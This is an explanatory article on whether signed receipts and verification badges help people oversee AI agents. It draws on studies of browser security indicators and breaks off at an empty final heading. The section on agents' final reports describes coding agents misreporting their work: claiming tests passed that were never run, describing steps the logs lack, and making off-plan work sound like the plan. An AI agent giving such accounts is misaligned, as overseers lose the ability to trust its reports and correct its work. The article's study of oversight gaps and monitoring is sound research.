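# Do cryptographic receipts and verification badges improve human oversight of AI agents?

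## What are verification artifacts, and what would count as better oversight?

A verification artifact is any record or mark that lets someone confirm a fact about an AI system's action. The two main kinds are receipts and badges. A receipt is a digitally signed record of a single action, and the signature lets people detect later changes to the record. A badge is a visible mark, like the padlock in a web browser, that indicates a check succeeded. Developers can now attach both to AI agents' work, hoping that the people responsible for the agents will catch more of their wrong actions. Whether that happens depends partly on the cryptography, but probably mostly on how people treat receipts and badges when they are busy with something else.

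### Agents and their overseers

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, often many in a row. A tool call is a request from the agent to another program or service, such as a request to send an email or make a payment. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. When a part runs low, the agent asks suppliers for prices and chooses a supplier. It places the order only after a procurement manager has agreed to the price, and then it tracks the delivery. The manager is the overseer, the person expected to notice and stop or correct the agent's wrong actions. The overseer is often the agent's user. The operator, the company or person running the agent's software, may be someone else.

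An overseer can approve or refuse an action before the agent takes it, as the manager does with the price. They can also watch the agent work and interrupt it, or review the record afterwards and correct any mistakes. People combine these methods. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks by default for approval of each action, and its users can also interrupt it while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users interrupted about 5% of the agent's turns and more experienced users about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work between starting and stopping.

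Approval prompts wear people out, and watching an agent work takes continuous attention. Review afterwards helps most with actions that someone can undo, which seems to be nearly all of them. In a sample of almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An AI model did the classifying, without information about what happened downstream. Even at that rate, agents that take a very large number of actions would take many irreversible ones.

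Agents also now work for longer than most people would want to watch. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, was nearly five hours, which Anthropic cited in February 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these are hours of skilled human work, and the agent may finish much sooner. The estimate is also becoming out of date. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported fast progress in public models and growing difficulty in measuring it.

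Everyday use is more modest, but an overseer who wanted to read every action as it happened would still typically have only seconds for each. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each instruction to Claude Code set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. In the company's earlier study, the median turn lasted around 45 seconds, though the longest 0.1% ran past 45 minutes. The estimate of seconds per action is rough because it combines a mean with a median. Bigger jobs involve more actions, and the test tasks in *AgencyBench* (Liu, 2026) take an average of 90 tool calls and hours of running time.

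### Hashes, signatures and transparency logs

Receipts rest on two pieces of cryptography, and sometimes on a third.

A hash is a short string of characters that a fixed mathematical procedure computes from a file or message. One common procedure, SHA-256, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, however long the input is. The same input always gives the same hash. Changing 480 dollars to 4,800 in a payment order produces a completely different hash, and there is no known practical way to write a second order with the same hash as the first. So anyone who kept the original hash can tell whether the order has changed since. But a hash doesn't show who made it, so someone who alters the order can compute a new hash and replace both.

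A digital signature deals with that. The signer holds a pair of linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Signing software combines the hash of the message with the private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can test whether the signature fits the message. If it does, someone with the private key signed exactly this message. A valid signature doesn't show that the message is true, since people and software can sign false statements.

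That leaves the signer free to discard an embarrassing record or sign a revised version of it. A transparency log makes this harder. It is a public record whose keeper can add entries but cannot remove or change them without detection. Typically, the log's software hashes every entry, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until a single top hash remains, which depends on every entry. Once the keeper has published the top hash, a change to any old entry produces a mismatch. In a log of a million entries, it takes only about twenty hashes to prove that a given entry is there. But someone has to keep the old top hashes and compare them with the new ones, and the log cannot show an action that nobody entered in it.

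Most software already keeps an ordinary log. In the design that Prakash describes, the system running the agent stores the result of each step so that after a crash it can skip the finished steps and continue. The log needs no signature for this, but whoever controls the system can usually edit it without leaving a trace. Editing a receipt breaks its signature unless the editor also holds the private key. It therefore matters who signs, and receipt formats differ on this. A badge need not involve cryptography. A designer can display the same green tick because software has just checked a signed receipt, because the operator vouches for the action, or for no reason.

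These artifacts can be seen as different ways of communicating with the overseer. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008) sorts security messages into warnings, notices, status indicators, training and policies. A receipt that someone can open and read is a notice, like the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, which are one of Cranor's own examples. A receipt reduced to a tick in the corner of the screen is a status indicator. If the software interrupts the overseer when a check fails, that is a warning. Cranor also places messages on a scale from passive to active. The most passive indicators appear on the screen without interrupting anyone, while the most active warnings stop people from continuing until they respond. The same signed record can therefore be easy or very hard to ignore, depending on how it is presented.

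### What "better" means

Oversight improves when overseers stop more wrong actions without refusing more right ones or taking too much time. Wrong actions include mistakes and overreach, where an agent goes beyond what the person asked for.

The hit rate is the share of wrong actions that the overseer stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right actions that the overseer refuses. Oversight has to be judged on both rates, because an overseer can get a perfect hit rate by refusing everything, which makes the agent useless, or avoid all false alarms by approving everything. If red marks make overseers nervous and they refuse more of everything, both rates rise, but the overseers may be no better than before at telling wrong actions from right ones. A screen full of green ticks could lower both rates.

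If wrong actions are rare, even an overseer with a low false-alarm rate can block more right actions than wrong ones. Suppose an agent performs 1,000 actions, 10 of them wrong, and the overseer stops 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The overseer then stops 8 wrong actions and about 50 right ones. If reading receipts adds ten seconds to each action, the overseer also spends nearly three extra hours. This might be worthwhile for bank transfers, but it would not be for renaming files.

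An overseer can feel more confident without overseeing any better, but the two are easy to confuse because confidence is much easier to measure. Older research on safety warnings had the same problem. Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002) note in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* that studies measure a warning's effectiveness in different ways, such as by people's opinions of it or by what they remember, and that very little research had compared the methods. A warning can score well on opinion and memory while people go on doing the dangerous thing. Likewise, if users report that they trust an agent more once it produces receipts, that is evidence about trust, and it would be evidence of better oversight only if they also stopped more wrong actions or refused fewer right ones. If their trust rose but their hit rate stayed the same, the receipts might even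 have done harm by encouraging people to hand over riskier work.

### From noticing to acting

After an artifact appears on a screen, a person must complete several steps to stop an action, and failure at any step can end the process. Warnings researchers have a standard model of these steps, the Communication-Human Information Processing model, which Wogalter and others developed for things like product labels and safety signs. In this model, a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver. According to Mayhorn and Wogalter's *Preface to the Special Issue*, the receiver must then switch attention to the message, keep attention on it, understand and remember it, believe it, feel motivated to comply, and act, in that order.

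Cranor adapted the model to computer security. The main additions were interference, because an attacker or a technical fault may disrupt or fake a message, and capability, because designers sometimes ask people to do things they cannot do. Applied to AI agents, the model implies that an overseer must notice the artifact, understand it, check it, make the right decision and be able to act on it.

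People notice warnings less reliably than designers tend to assume. In one study that Cranor cites, 25% of participants said they had not noticed passive warnings about fraudulent websites in a browser toolbar, even though the researchers had told them to look. Placement can make a large difference. Wogalter and colleagues cite an experiment in which 98% of participants noticed a warning fixed to the file cabinet they were using. A toolbar and a cabinet are too different for the gap between these figures to mean much, but other studies also support the general advice to put a warning close in time and space to the hazard. For an agent, that would favour a mark next to the "send payment" button over one on a separate audit page.

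To understand a badge, an overseer needs to know which check it stands for. "Verified" might mean that nobody has altered the record, that the agent had permission, or that the payment went to the right supplier. An overseer who notices and reads a badge showing that the record is unaltered, but thinks it confirms the supplier, ends up worse informed.

An overseer has to check a raw receipt before reaching a verdict, a step that ordinary warnings mostly don't require because they already contain one. Nobody can check a signature by eye. Cranor opens with a joke from a 2002 book on network security that humans have "unacceptable speed and accuracy" at cryptographic operations. In practice, the overseer has to run a tool, or trust one that has already run, and then compare the contents of the receipt with what they asked for.

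People's decisions also depend on their beliefs and motives. One participant in a study of browser warnings reasoned that the site couldn't be so bad if the warning still let them proceed. People may reason the same way about an approval prompt with a large "allow" button. Acting on a decision then requires a working stop control and enough time to use it, for example before a payment goes out.

An invented example shows how these losses compound. Suppose an agent takes 100 wrong actions, each of which produces a visible sign of failure. The overseer notices 50% of the signs, understands 60% of those, and acts on 70% of the ones understood:

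100 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21

So the overseer stops 21 wrong actions and misses 79, although no single rate looks terrible. Perfecting any one step would still leave most wrong actions unstopped. The total would rise to 42 if the overseer noticed every sign, or to 35 if they understood every sign they noticed. Stronger cryptography would not change any of the three rates. The example also makes two favorable assumptions, that software has already done the checking and that every wrong action produces a sign. If the overseer had to check each receipt by hand and skipped a third of them, the 21 would fall to 14. The calculation also leaves out wrong actions with valid receipts.

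Multiplication simplifies real behaviour. Cranor warns that people may skip or repeat steps, and describes a case in which misunderstanding did no damage. Some users took a browser's fraud warning for a temporary fault on the website, and kept clicking the link in the email to get around it. The browser blocked the page by default each time, so they never reached the fraudulent site, and their understanding of the warning hardly affected the outcome.

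### Three possible readers

That case raises the question of who, or what, should read a receipt. The overseer at the screen is the obvious candidate, and the one for whom the whole chain has to hold, usually within seconds. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini, 2023) reports a rule from a security team at Microsoft: interrupt people only when they need to be involved and can realistically make a better-informed choice. An overseer can make such a choice if they know which supplier the company meant to pay, but not by looking at a 64-character hash.

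Software can check the signature on every receipt and block an action or alert a person when a check fails. Cranor recommends looking for tasks to automate before trying to improve human performance at them, and signature checking is a clear candidate. But software can enforce only the conditions that someone has specified. A payment cap is easy to specify, but a rule against ordering from any supplier the company is in a dispute with is harder, particularly if the dispute began that morning.

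The auditor comes later, with more time and usually less reason to take the operator's word. Signatures and transparency logs are most useful to auditors, since an operator under investigation has a motive to alter an ordinary log. But an auditor depends on what others chose to keep. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 AI systems built to do scientific research and found that 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or step-by-step records that an outsider would need to reproduce a run. Those are mostly academic projects, and companies that deploy agents may keep more or less. An auditor also can't stop a payment that went out last month. Audits can affect wrong actions only indirectly, through refunds, tighter spending limits, or more care from operators who expect an audit.

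## What does a receipt prove about an agent's action, and what does it leave open?

When an agent finishes a job, it usually writes a short message describing what it did, and many users read nothing else. This message is the agent's own account of its work, and nothing guarantees that it is complete or true.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with what the agents had done. The researchers used a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with programming agents, mostly Claude Code. The software around each agent logged every tool call as it happened, 355,942 in all, and the agents had no part in writing these logs. For the 5,115 sessions with both a log and a final report, the researchers split the report into separate claims and matched each claim to an action in the log. On average, the reports mentioned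 9.4% of the actions.

That figure makes the reports look worse than they are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, but a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. The method also credits each claim with at most one action, so a four-claim report on 59 actions could not score above 7%, even if one claim, such as "renamed the function everywhere", covered a dozen edits. Omissions were also not much of a warning sign, since reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

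The false claims are more worrying. In one report, the agent claimed that all tests had passed, when it had only searched through the test files and never run them. In another, it described sending changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no such step. It isn't clear how common such claims are. A language model judged the harder claims, and it agreed poorly with a human coder, mostly because it gave the agent too much credit. The human coder found no support in the log for 63 of 99 claims, but these were a selected sample of the harder ones, so the rate for all claims could be much lower. When the agent had departed from its original plan, its reports also tended to make the work sound closer to that plan than it was, and these are the cases where an overseer most needs an accurate account.

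An ordinary log was enough to expose these false claims, so much of the benefit people hope to get from receipts comes from having any record the agent didn't write. The cryptography adds a narrower benefit by protecting that record from people who might change it afterwards.

### The contents of a receipt

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, gives a compact example, in which an agent searches a user's inbox and finds three emails.

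| Field | In the example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique code | Lets the agent's report point to this receipt |
| Tool | email_search | Names the program that the agent called |
| Input hash | Hash of the search request | Confirms what the agent asked for, to someone who has the request |
| Output hash | Hash of the raw results | Confirms what came back, to someone who has the results |
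| Result | 3 emails, plus facts such as a sender and subject | Allows a quick comparison with the agent's report |
| Time | Date and time of the call, and its length (150 milliseconds) | Places the call among other events |
| Signature | A code computed with a secret key | Reveals later changes to the fields it covers |

The hashes keep receipts small and private, but someone who has only the receipt can't tell what the agent searched for.

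What a receipt proves also depends on which fields the signature covers. Basu writes that changing the number of results would break the signature, but the published formula includes only the identifier, the tool, the two hashes and the time. Under that formula, someone could change the result count from 3 to 5 and the signature would still be valid. A checker could recover the true count from the original results, whose hash the signature protects, but only if somebody had kept them.

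### Making and checking one

The steps are similar across most designs. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, sets them out in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. To make a receipt, the signer's software does the following:

1. It fills in the fields.
2. It puts them into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no spaces between them. Otherwise two programs could write the same content differently and disagree about the signature.
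3. It signs the standard form with the private key.
4. It attaches the signature and an identifier for the key.

To check the receipt, another program puts the fields into the same standard form, finds the signer's public key, and uses it to test whether the signature matches the fields. If the program has the original input or output, it can also hash it and compare the result with the hash in the receipt.

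A careless checker is easiest to fool when finding the public key. A forger can create a new pair of keys, sign a false receipt with the private key and enclose the public one, and the signature will verify. Farley therefore requires checkers to get the key from somewhere other than the receipt, such as a website whose identity they have confirmed. Farley added this requirement after a public test of an earlier version exposed the gap, and considers a signature checked against an enclosed key worse than no signature because it gives false assurance.

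### Who holds the signing key

In existing proposals, the key holder may be the software running the agent, a checkpoint that the operator runs, or the service that the agent calls.

In Basu's design, the runtime (the software that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls) holds the key used to make receipts. The language model that writes the agent's reports never sees the key. After each tool call, the runtime makes a receipt and gives the model the tool's output and the receipt's identifier. In its answer, the model cites a receipt for each factual claim and labels the type of support, such as a direct reading of the output or an inference from it. Checking software then looks up the receipts. It flags a claim if, for example, the answer mentions five emails and the receipt records three, and it flags an invented tool call if the answer cites a receipt that doesn't exist.

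Basu tested this on 1,800 artificial scenarios in four languages, and planted an error in two-thirds of the scenarios. The system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false statements that a search had found nothing, and 87.6% of wrong counts. It also flagged 4% of the scenarios without errors, and added less than 15 milliseconds per answer. It caught fewer of the inferences presented as facts (82.3%), partly because it relies on the model to label its inferences correctly. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six kinds of error, which were equally common in the test, average about 87%.

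The operator, or anyone else who controls the runtime, can make a valid receipt for a search that never ran. Basu also signs receipts with HMAC, which uses the same secret key to create and check signatures. An outside auditor who had the key could therefore forge receipts, so HMAC is better suited to a program checking its own agent than to an audit.

Basu's software also turns its checks into labels for the user, which serve as badges. Claims labelled "fully verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, compared with 94.2% for "mostly verified", 82.5% for "partial" and 23.4% for "unreliable". Claims labelled "ungrounded", which had no tool evidence behind them, were correct 71.2% of the time. In most of the 1.3% of "fully verified" claims that were wrong, the tool had returned wrong information, the agent had reported it accurately, and the receipt was valid.

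These labels track accuracy well, but the percentages depend on the mix of errors in the test. Real agents probably make errors in fewer than two-thirds of their answers, though those errors may be subtler than the planted ones, and the share of tools that return bad data could be higher or lower than in the test. The labels also apply to claims, and an agent can accurately describe an action that was a mistake.

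Farley's format is mainly for gateways, which are programs that an operator runs between an agent and its tools to check each request against the operator's rules. The receipt records the tool, the time and the gateway's decision, which may be to allow the request, deny it, limit its rate or hold it for a person's approval. It can also include a hash of the rules.

Such a receipt can contradict an agent's report that it had permission to delete a database. It stops an intruder or an employee who lacks the key from quietly changing an old "deny" to "allow". If the operator publishes its rules, an outsider can hash them and confirm which version the receipt refers to.

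But an "allow" receipt shows only that the gateway gave permission. The tool might never have run, or it might have failed, so Farley asks for a separate receipt after the call to record what happened. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, forbids issuers from presenting a receipt as evidence that a named person approved the exact action beforehand, that the receiving system reported success, or that the intended effect occurred.

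The operator also holds the key. It can sign a false decision, put a false date on a true one, or send an embarrassing request around the gateway. Farley's format has an optional field for the evidence behind a decision, such as an outside body's confirmation that the agent may use some data. The operator fills in this field too, so the outside body's name proves nothing unless that body has added its own signature with a key the operator doesn't control.

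*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's call sign the receipt. Under its protocol, Sello, an agent booking a flight, for example, would present the airline with a digital pass containing the public key of the agent's owner, who is often also the overseer. The airline makes the booking, writes a receipt and encrypts it so that only the owner can read it. It then signs the receipt and submits it to a public transparency log. Later, the owner searches the log for receipts linked to that pass, checks the airline's signatures and decrypts the contents.

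The operator can no longer invent a booking, because it can't produce the airline's signature. It also can't erase a booking from the log. The log makes it harder to falsify dates as well. A thief who steals the airline's key can write any time in a receipt, but the log records when the receipt arrives. Once the airline has reported the theft, Sello rejects receipts that reached the log after the reported time, whatever date they carry.

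The airline can still sign something false, alone or together with the operator. Figuera's main defence is that real actions often involve several services, so a made-up action would lack some of the expected receipts. This helps with a complicated trip but does little for a single purchase. Even if the airline is independent of the operator, it has an interest in its own sales, which matters if the dispute is over a refund.

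Receipts take little time or storage to make. On Figuera's laptop, each took about 0.45 milliseconds to create and filled 467 bytes. But services have no strong reason to issue them, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. Most of the seven rival designs in Figuera's survey leave the signing key with the agent or its operator. An overseer who sees a receipt in the near future should probably assume that the agent or operator holds the key, and treat the receipt as the operator's signed statement about its own agent.

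### Missing receipts

A signer can make deletions visible by including in each receipt a hash of the one before. Suppose an agent takes five actions and the operator deletes the third receipt. The fourth still contains the third one's hash, so a checker who compares it with the hash of the second receipt will see a mismatch. Reordering the receipts also causes a mismatch.

But if the operator deletes the fifth receipt, no other receipt refers to it, and the first four still form a valid chain. Farley points out that the latest receipt is usually the one an operator would most like to hide. This makes sense if people tend to stop an agent soon after it does something wrong.

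A signed statement of how many receipts exist and the last one's hash makes it possible to detect when receipts are missing from the end. Someone has to keep that statement where the operator can't reach it, or the operator can delete it along with the receipt. Even then, it protects only the receipts that existed when the operator signed it. If checking software has no such statement, Toraman requires it to report that it can't tell whether the end is missing. Reporting only "valid" would be technically correct about the four receipts but very misleading about the agent, which may have taken later actions they don't show.

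An operator with the key can also rewrite the chain from any point and sign it again, or keep two chains and show them to different people. Auditors can catch either trick by comparing hashes with someone who saw another version, but this won't reveal an action that never entered the chain. Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, therefore rules out the claim that a log shows everything an agent did. A log can show that nobody has altered it since its creation, provided nobody has misused the key.

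Receipts can also be missing in Sello. If an agent uses only services that issue no receipts, its owner sees an empty log and can't tell whether the agent was idle or using those services. If twenty receipts match a search and the company running the log returns only ten, those ten still pass every test. The owner could download the whole log, or services could send each receipt to several logs, but both options take more work. In practice, a missing receipt is weak evidence that an action didn't happen, even when the set of receipts looks complete.

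### Proposals, not standards

None of these formats is an established standard. Farley, Toraman and Sahu each wrote an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the IETF. A draft expires after six months unless its author replaces it, and the IETF allows people to cite it only as "work in progress". The IETF lists Farley's and Toraman's drafts as individual submissions, outside the streams that lead to publication. Sello is one independent researcher's project.

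Sahu names seven competing drafts for similar records, and the formats are incompatible. To link two receipts, Sahu's method hashes the earlier one exactly as the signer sent it, while Farley's converts it to a standard form first, so a checker built for one would generally reject a valid chain from the other. The details are also still changing. Reviewers found contradictions in two successive versions of Farley's draft about which data the signature covers, and Farley corrected them in the next version each time.

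General work on transparency logs is further along. In June 2026 the IETF published RFC 9943, an architecture for registering signed statements in such logs, and Toraman's draft adapts it to agents. As of August, though, nobody had published a reproducible demonstration of an outside log accepting Toraman's receipts.

### Sound records of wrong actions

A finished standard would make receipts easier to check, but a sound record can still accompany a false claim. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore run two separate tests in *Actions with Receipts*. Their receipts are for agents that answer questions from documents. Each receipt ties a claim in the answer to the passage it cites, the document version, and the sequence of actions that led to the answer. The integrity test checks whether these pieces belong together, and the support test checks whether the passage backs up the claim.

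Tying the pieces together greatly improves integrity. Without it, someone could take a genuine citation from one answer and attach it to a claim in another. The researchers tried 1,280 substitutions like this, and their receipts exposed 1,275. When they moved a claim, an ordinary citation stored beside a separate log exposed the change only about 18% of the time.

Checking whether a passage supports a claim proved much harder than detecting a damaged receipt. The researchers damaged valid receipts in nine ways, for example by altering a quotation or reordering events, and the software rejected all 144 damaged receipts. They then gave it 16 intact receipts with misleading claims, and it accepted all 16. They expected this because the basic support test only checks whether at least half of the claim's words appear in the passage. It would accept the passage "this ticket is not refundable" as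 support for the claim "this ticket is refundable".

On 384 pairs of claims and passages that people had judged independently, a stricter test that also looked for conflicts between the two accepted 7% of the unsupported claims, compared with 32% for the word-matching test. The stricter test still makes errors, and signing its results can't remove them. The integrity results also assume that the software records the agent's work faithfully.

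Even a perfect support test would not show whether the agent did what it was asked to do, which is what an overseer most wants to know. Suppose a user asks for a refundable ticket for the 14th, and the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for the 15th. If the airline uses Sello and signs an accurate receipt, every check can still pass. The signature is valid, and the receipt is in the log. The input hash matches the request that the airline received, because the agent did ask for the 15th. The status field reads "success". If the operator runs a gateway, its receipt reads "allow" because the fare was below the spending limit. The agent reports that it booked a ticket for the 15th, and Basu's software can label that report "fully verified".

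The error happened between the user's request and the agent's call to the airline, and none of the receipts covers that step. The input hash can be used to check what the agent asked the airline for, but it contains nothing about the user's request to the agent. Toraman, whose draft opens with an agent booking a flight, writes that a receipt doesn't show the agent was "correct, safe, or wise".

The receipt still has some value here. If the agent had reported a refundable ticket for the 14th, software could have caught the false report by comparing it with the airline's response. The user could also use the receipt in a dispute to prove what the agent bought. But the airline issues the receipt only after the sale, when even a careful reader can do little about a non-refundable ticket. The reader might not see the problem anyway, because Sello's standard fields contain hashes of the booking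 details. The date and fare type would be visible only if the airline chose to add them or the user had the original messages.

The Delegation Receipt Protocol, a draft posted at the IETF, aims to address this gap by having the user sign limits on what the agent may do before it starts work. If the limits included "refundable" and "the 14th", software could compare them with the booking before any payment. But someone has to write those conditions in a form that software can test. If the user signs only a general permission to book travel under $600, the wrong ticket is also authorised.

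The table assumes that the checker got the signer's public key from a trustworthy source.

| Question | Does a valid receipt settle it? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Origin: who issued the record? | Yes, as far as the key | A thief with the key can issue receipts too |
| Integrity: has anyone changed it? | Yes, for the fields under the signature | The key holder can sign a new version, which shows up only if someone kept the old one or its hash |
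| Time: when did the signer issue it? | Partly | The signer chooses the date, but a transparency log can show that the receipt existed by a certain time |
| Execution: did the action happen? | Only on the signer's word | A gateway's "allow" is permission, while a service's receipt is a report from the other party |
| Completeness: are all the actions here? | No | Links expose gaps in the middle, an outside count can expose a missing end, and unrecorded actions stay invisible |
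| Fit: did the action match the request? | No | Someone has to compare it with what the user asked for |
| Wisdom: was it a good idea? | No | Someone has to know the user's circumstances and judge |

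## Do people notice and understand signs that something has been verified?

A badge on an agent's action would show a few of those answers as a small mark on a screen. Browsers, banks and online shops have long used such marks, and researchers have warned since at least 2002 that people misunderstand them. The closest precedents are passive indicators that appear when all is well, so they can warn people only by being absent. To benefit from that warning, a person has to remember that the mark should be there, notice that it is missing, and treat its absence as a reason to stop.

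### The padlock, the company name and the bank's picture

A browser displays a padlock next to a site's address when it has an encrypted (HTTPS) connection to the site, which prevents anyone on the network in between from reading or altering what is sent. The site needs a certificate for this, and to get the ordinary kind its owner only has to prove control of the address, which is cheap and easy. Felt, Reeder and colleagues (2016) point out in *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators* that the site itself may still be malicious. For example, a thief who registers a misspelled version of a bank's address can get a padlock for it.

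Extended validation (EV) certificates were meant to identify the business behind a site. The issuer spent days or weeks confirming that a legal entity owned the site, and charged more for it. Browsers usually displayed the entity's name and country next to the address. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) describes some weaknesses. Customers of the finance site mint.com saw the name "Intuit Inc.", which many may not have recognised. One researcher registered a second "Stripe, Inc." in a different US state from the payments company, and obtained a genuine EV certificate for it. Another got one for a company called "Identity Verified".

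Some banks used a site-authentication image, a picture that the customer chose when signing up. At each login, the customer typed a username and the bank displayed the picture above the password box. A simple fake site wouldn't know which picture to show, so banks told customers not to enter their password if the picture was missing. A more capable attacker could get the picture and display it by relaying messages between the customer and the real bank.

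### Marks that people did not see

People can't use a verification mark they don't notice. In *Exploring User Reactions to New Browser Cues for Extended Validation Certificates*, Sobey, Biddle and colleagues (2008) tracked the eyes of 28 people, mostly students, as they looked up prices in seven online shops and rated how willing they would be to buy there with their own credit card. A test version of Firefox marked extended validation certificates with a small clickable area beside the address, which none of the 28 noticed. Fifteen noticed a larger version with up to three green lights, and three used it in their decisions. Nobody clicked on either version to find out more.

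The participants spent most of their time looking at the shop. The 15 who looked at any security mark spent about 9% of their time looking at the browser's frame, where such marks appear, and the other 13 spent 3.5%. The older padlock drew more attention in some studies. Felt and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment by Whalen and Inkpen in which most participants looked at the padlock while doing ordinary online tasks.

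Thompson and colleagues tested whether people would notice when an EV display was wrong. They showed 1,242 people in the US and UK a picture of a PayPal or HSBC login page. The country code next to the company's name was either correct, missing, or changed to that of Mexico, Russia or Brazil. How comfortable people felt about logging in did not differ significantly between versions. At most 8% of any American group and 5% of any British group remarked on the country code, and one of these people wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit." A second survey, of 595 people, found no significant difference between a Safari display that included the company's name and one that only coloured the address green.

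In both surveys, people said they felt comfortable because of the padlock, their knowledge of the company, or the look of the page. They hardly ever gave the EV display as a reason. Most people also relied on the page in a third survey, in which 1,180 Americans saw a Google login page at an address belonging to tinyurl.com. When asked to identify the website, 85% answered Google. The researchers tried seven ways of displaying the address, some of which made the real owner much more prominent, but none significantly changed how comfortable people felt.

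### Marks that people did not miss

In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) removed familiar security marks. They recruited 67 customers of one bank around Harvard University, nearly all students, and excluded customers who didn't know about the bank's site-authentication image or had never used it. Each participant worked alone on a laptop, doing small banking tasks such as looking up the date of the last statement. One group used their own accounts. A second group played a doctor with a test account, and a third played the same role but was also told that the doctor cared about keeping the password safe.

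After one normal login, software on the laptop began to imitate an attack. At the next login, the padlock and the "https" in the address were missing. At the following login, they were still missing, and a notice had replaced the customer's picture. It said the bank was upgrading the feature and misspelled "maintenance". At the last login, a full-page browser warning replaced the password page and advised people not to continue. The table gives the number who entered their password each time, excluding people whose response the researchers couldn't confirm.

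| What the participant saw | Role | Role, told security mattered | Own account | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No padlock or "https" | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 27 of 27 | 63 of 63 |
| Picture missing as well | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 25 | 58 of 60 |
| Full-page warning | 10 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 8 of 22 | 30 of 57 |

Nobody mentioned the missing padlock when asked about difficulties with the task, but three people brought up the padlock or "https" later, when explaining their response to another clue, so some had known about it. Two people stopped when the picture was missing, and both gave that as their reason. Nearly half stopped at the warning page, but the comparison is rough because everyone encountered the clues in the same order and may have grown more suspicious along the way.

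### Were the participants careless because it was a study?

People who play a role in a study may be careless because the password at risk isn't theirs. Schechter and colleagues designed their experiment partly to test this, and confirmed it. Participants using their own accounts withheld their passwords sooner than the two role-playing groups combined (p = 0.037), though not significantly sooner than the group that played a role without the security instruction.

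But almost all of the difference came from the warning page, where 63% of the role players and 36% of the people using their own accounts went ahead. The two groups did not differ when the padlock was missing, and when the picture was missing, 100% and 92% went ahead. Role-playing therefore seems to exaggerate how often people ignore a full-screen warning, but it can't explain much of the failure of the passive marks, because people with their own money at stake ignored those too.

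Patrick (2007), in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, argued that even the own-account figures were too high. People given a list of tasks by researchers in a university classroom would want to finish them and would assume the researchers wouldn't put them in danger. The study may also have lost its most cautious volunteers, because three people refused to sign the consent form and five said they couldn't remember their login details, which might have been an excuse. These are reasonable objections, but the missing volunteers can't account for the result. If all eight had joined the own-account group and refused to log in without the picture, 23 of 33, or 70%, would still have entered their passwords.

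Lee and Bauer (2014) later moved the test out of the classroom in *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*. They built a realistic bank website and recruited 482 people online, supposedly to test how it handled deposits. Most participants logged in five times over at least five days, from wherever they liked, and the money in the account was their pay. At the last login, an "under maintenance" notice replaced the security image for five minutes. Participants could log in safely if they waited or emailed the researchers, and some did, but 73% entered their password while the image was missing. Neither higher pay nor stronger reminders about security made a difference.

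That is better than 92%, and suggests that Patrick was partly right. But the participants still knew they were in a study of a bank website, and only a field experiment avoids that problem. In January 2019, Google hid the EV display from a random 1% of Chrome users for two weeks and compared them with another 1% who still had it. Each group included millions of copies of the browser. Users in the first group still saw a padlock, but no longer saw the company's name on sites where they might have seen it many times before.

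Thompson and colleagues found almost no change in what people did. Users submitted forms at a rate of 43.49 per 100 visits to EV pages without the display and 43.45 with it. The true difference plausibly lies between a fall of 0.30 and a rise of 0.37, so the experiment would have detected even a small loss of confidence. Users were also about as likely to let Chrome fill in their credit card details, download files, and close the page with or without the display. On one of the 20 most visited EV sites, people without the display loaded fewer pages, about 14 each instead of 19, but the researchers couldn't adjust for how much each group browsed in general.

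All these sites were genuine, so the users who continued were right to. The result matters for security because a perfect copy of a site, without the company's EV certificate, would have looked the same to them. It is less informative about less convincing copies, where a missing company name might lead someone to check the address. The researchers also couldn't see whether people took other precautions, such as using a throwaway password.

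The EV display did lead more people to open a panel with information about the site's security, which appeared when they clicked on the display or the padlock. They opened it on 0.25% of EV page loads with the display and 0.02% without it. Over the two weeks, 4.65% of users with the display opened it at least once, compared with 0.45% of the others. In both groups, people opened the certificate itself on only about 0.002% of page loads. Thompson and colleagues suggest that some users were curious about the company's name, or that they clicked by accident because the display was a larger target. The researchers couldn't tell which, but if it was curiosity, a prominent mark can lead a few people to an explanation.

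### A narrow guarantee that people read as a broad one

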